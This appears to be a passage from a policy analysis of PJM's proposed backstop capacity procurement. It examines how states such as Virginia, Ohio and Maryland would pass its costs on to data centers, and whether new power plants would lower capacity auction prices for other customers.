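States set retail rates, so PJM can assign a cost to the right area but cannot decide whether a data center or a household there pays it. In its June paper, PJM (2026) said it would allocate wholesale costs so that states could allocate retail costs. In the July version, it acknowledged that if a state had no framework for charging data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned."

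A useful state rule must direct the backstop charge to data centers and make them keep paying if they close or use less power than planned. Securing those continued payments requires a contract that the data center company signs early, because a regulator has nobody to bill once a company has abandoned its site.

Two of the states with the most data centers in the PJM region already have rules of this kind. In November 2025 Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a separate rate class for Dominion Energy customers of 25 MW or more, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation, even if they use less. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved an AEP Ohio tariff that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the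 capacity they request, and to pay a fee if they cancel.

Regulators approved the Ohio and Virginia tariffs before PJM designed the backstop, so neither fits it exactly. AEP Ohio's tariff mainly protects other customers from the cost of wires, because Ohio customers can buy power from competing suppliers. Virginia's also covers generation, but a 14-year contract that starts in 2027 will end in 2041, while backstop commitments run until May 2043. Both states could still adapt these tariffs more easily than a state without them could write new ones.

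Utilities from seven states told PJM in the spring that they lacked the tariffs and approvals needed to contract for data centers' power supply. Some of them would need similar arrangements to pass on backstop charges. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel warned the state's regulator that, without decisive action, the July plan could cost existing customers of Baltimore Gas and Electric and Potomac Edison as much as $562 million.

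That estimate is based on a purchase of about 7,000 MW. If PJM bought only the 630 MW that Jefferies considers possible, and the two utilities' shares stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about $52 million. A smaller purchase may lower costs for Maryland's households more than any change in the allocation rule would.

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, supported the procurement and wanted PJM to hold it on schedule. According to the trade group Advanced Energy United, Moore argued that 15-year commitments would make those driving the need for new supply pay for it, and said PJM must make data centers pay for grid infrastructure. But the commitments fix only what the plants' owners receive, and Maryland will have to decide how much of that comes from data centers.

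In July, many distributors and the Data Center Coalition supported a joint proposal under which PJM would have billed only companies that had data center customers they could charge. This would have reduced the need for state rules.

### Will everyone else's capacity price rise or fall?

Customers who pay no backstop charge still pay the auction price for capacity through a load-serving entity. Some argue that data centers will take most of the new plants, leaving little spare capacity for everyone else. In April, CBRE, a real estate services company, expected that the few gas and battery projects able to start by June 2031 would probably sign only with data centers. PJM would then have to rely on small sources such as demand response for its own purchase.

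CBRE is probably right about who would get the plants. But a plant with a private contract generally still sells in the capacity auction, so the capacity price depends on how fast new supply grows compared with new demand, regardless of who signs for the plants.

A new plant built for a data center eases tight supply in the auction if the data center would have opened anyway. If the company opens the data center only because it found a plant, the added supply and demand roughly cancel out, and other customers are no better off. The market stays tight when data centers keep opening without enough new supply, and their demand still counts in the auction because FERC rejected the curtailment plan.

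New plants could push the price down, as the opposing argument holds, but more because of the capacity they add than because owners with backstop commitments must offer it at $0. A plant adds the same amount of supply at any offer below the auction price, and most new plants would offer low enough to sell even without the requirement.

A lower auction price could save customers a lot because it applies to all the capacity in the auction, 138 gigawatts in July. If PJM also bought the full 6,831 MW backstop at $555 per megawatt-day, customers as a group would save more than they paid for the backstop if the auction price fell by about $12, or less than 4%. Customers whose suppliers own plants or hold long contracts would gain less.

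But while the price is at the cap, a little new supply won't lower it, and even filling the July shortfall exactly probably wouldn't. The 2026/27 auction met its requirement with 139 MW to spare, and the price still reached the cap.

Suppose developers add 8,000 MW of accredited capacity by 2031 and no old plants close. If new data centers add 4,000 MW of peak load by then, the data centers would need about 3,760 MW of that capacity. The July shortfall would shrink to about 2,600 MW, and a price cap like today's would still set the price. If the shortfall is closer to 630 MW, as Jefferies thinks it might be, the same additions would leave a surplus of about 3,600 MW, and the price should fall.

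Prices will therefore fall if the recent cuts in utilities' forecasts reflect canceled data centers, or if new plants open faster than data centers do. But if the data centers are only slightly delayed, prices won't fall in the next few years, because most of the new plants will not open before the early 2030s.

By then the current price cap, which governors have relied on to protect customers, will have expired. A press release cited in Mondaq's *White House and Governors Call for PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* credited Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, with saving consumers "tens of billions of dollars" by securing federal support for an extension. PJM reran the July auction without the cap, and the result makes savings of that size plausible over two years.

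Without a cap, the price could rise well above $325 in a shortage, and extra supply could bring it down even before the shortage ended. New plants would then save ordinary customers more than they do now. The savings would reach the whole region, but only areas with growing large load would pay the backstop's charges. A household in an area with no data centers could get a lower capacity price without paying for the plants, while one in a fast-growing area without a data center tariff could pay for the plants on top of high capacity prices until they open.
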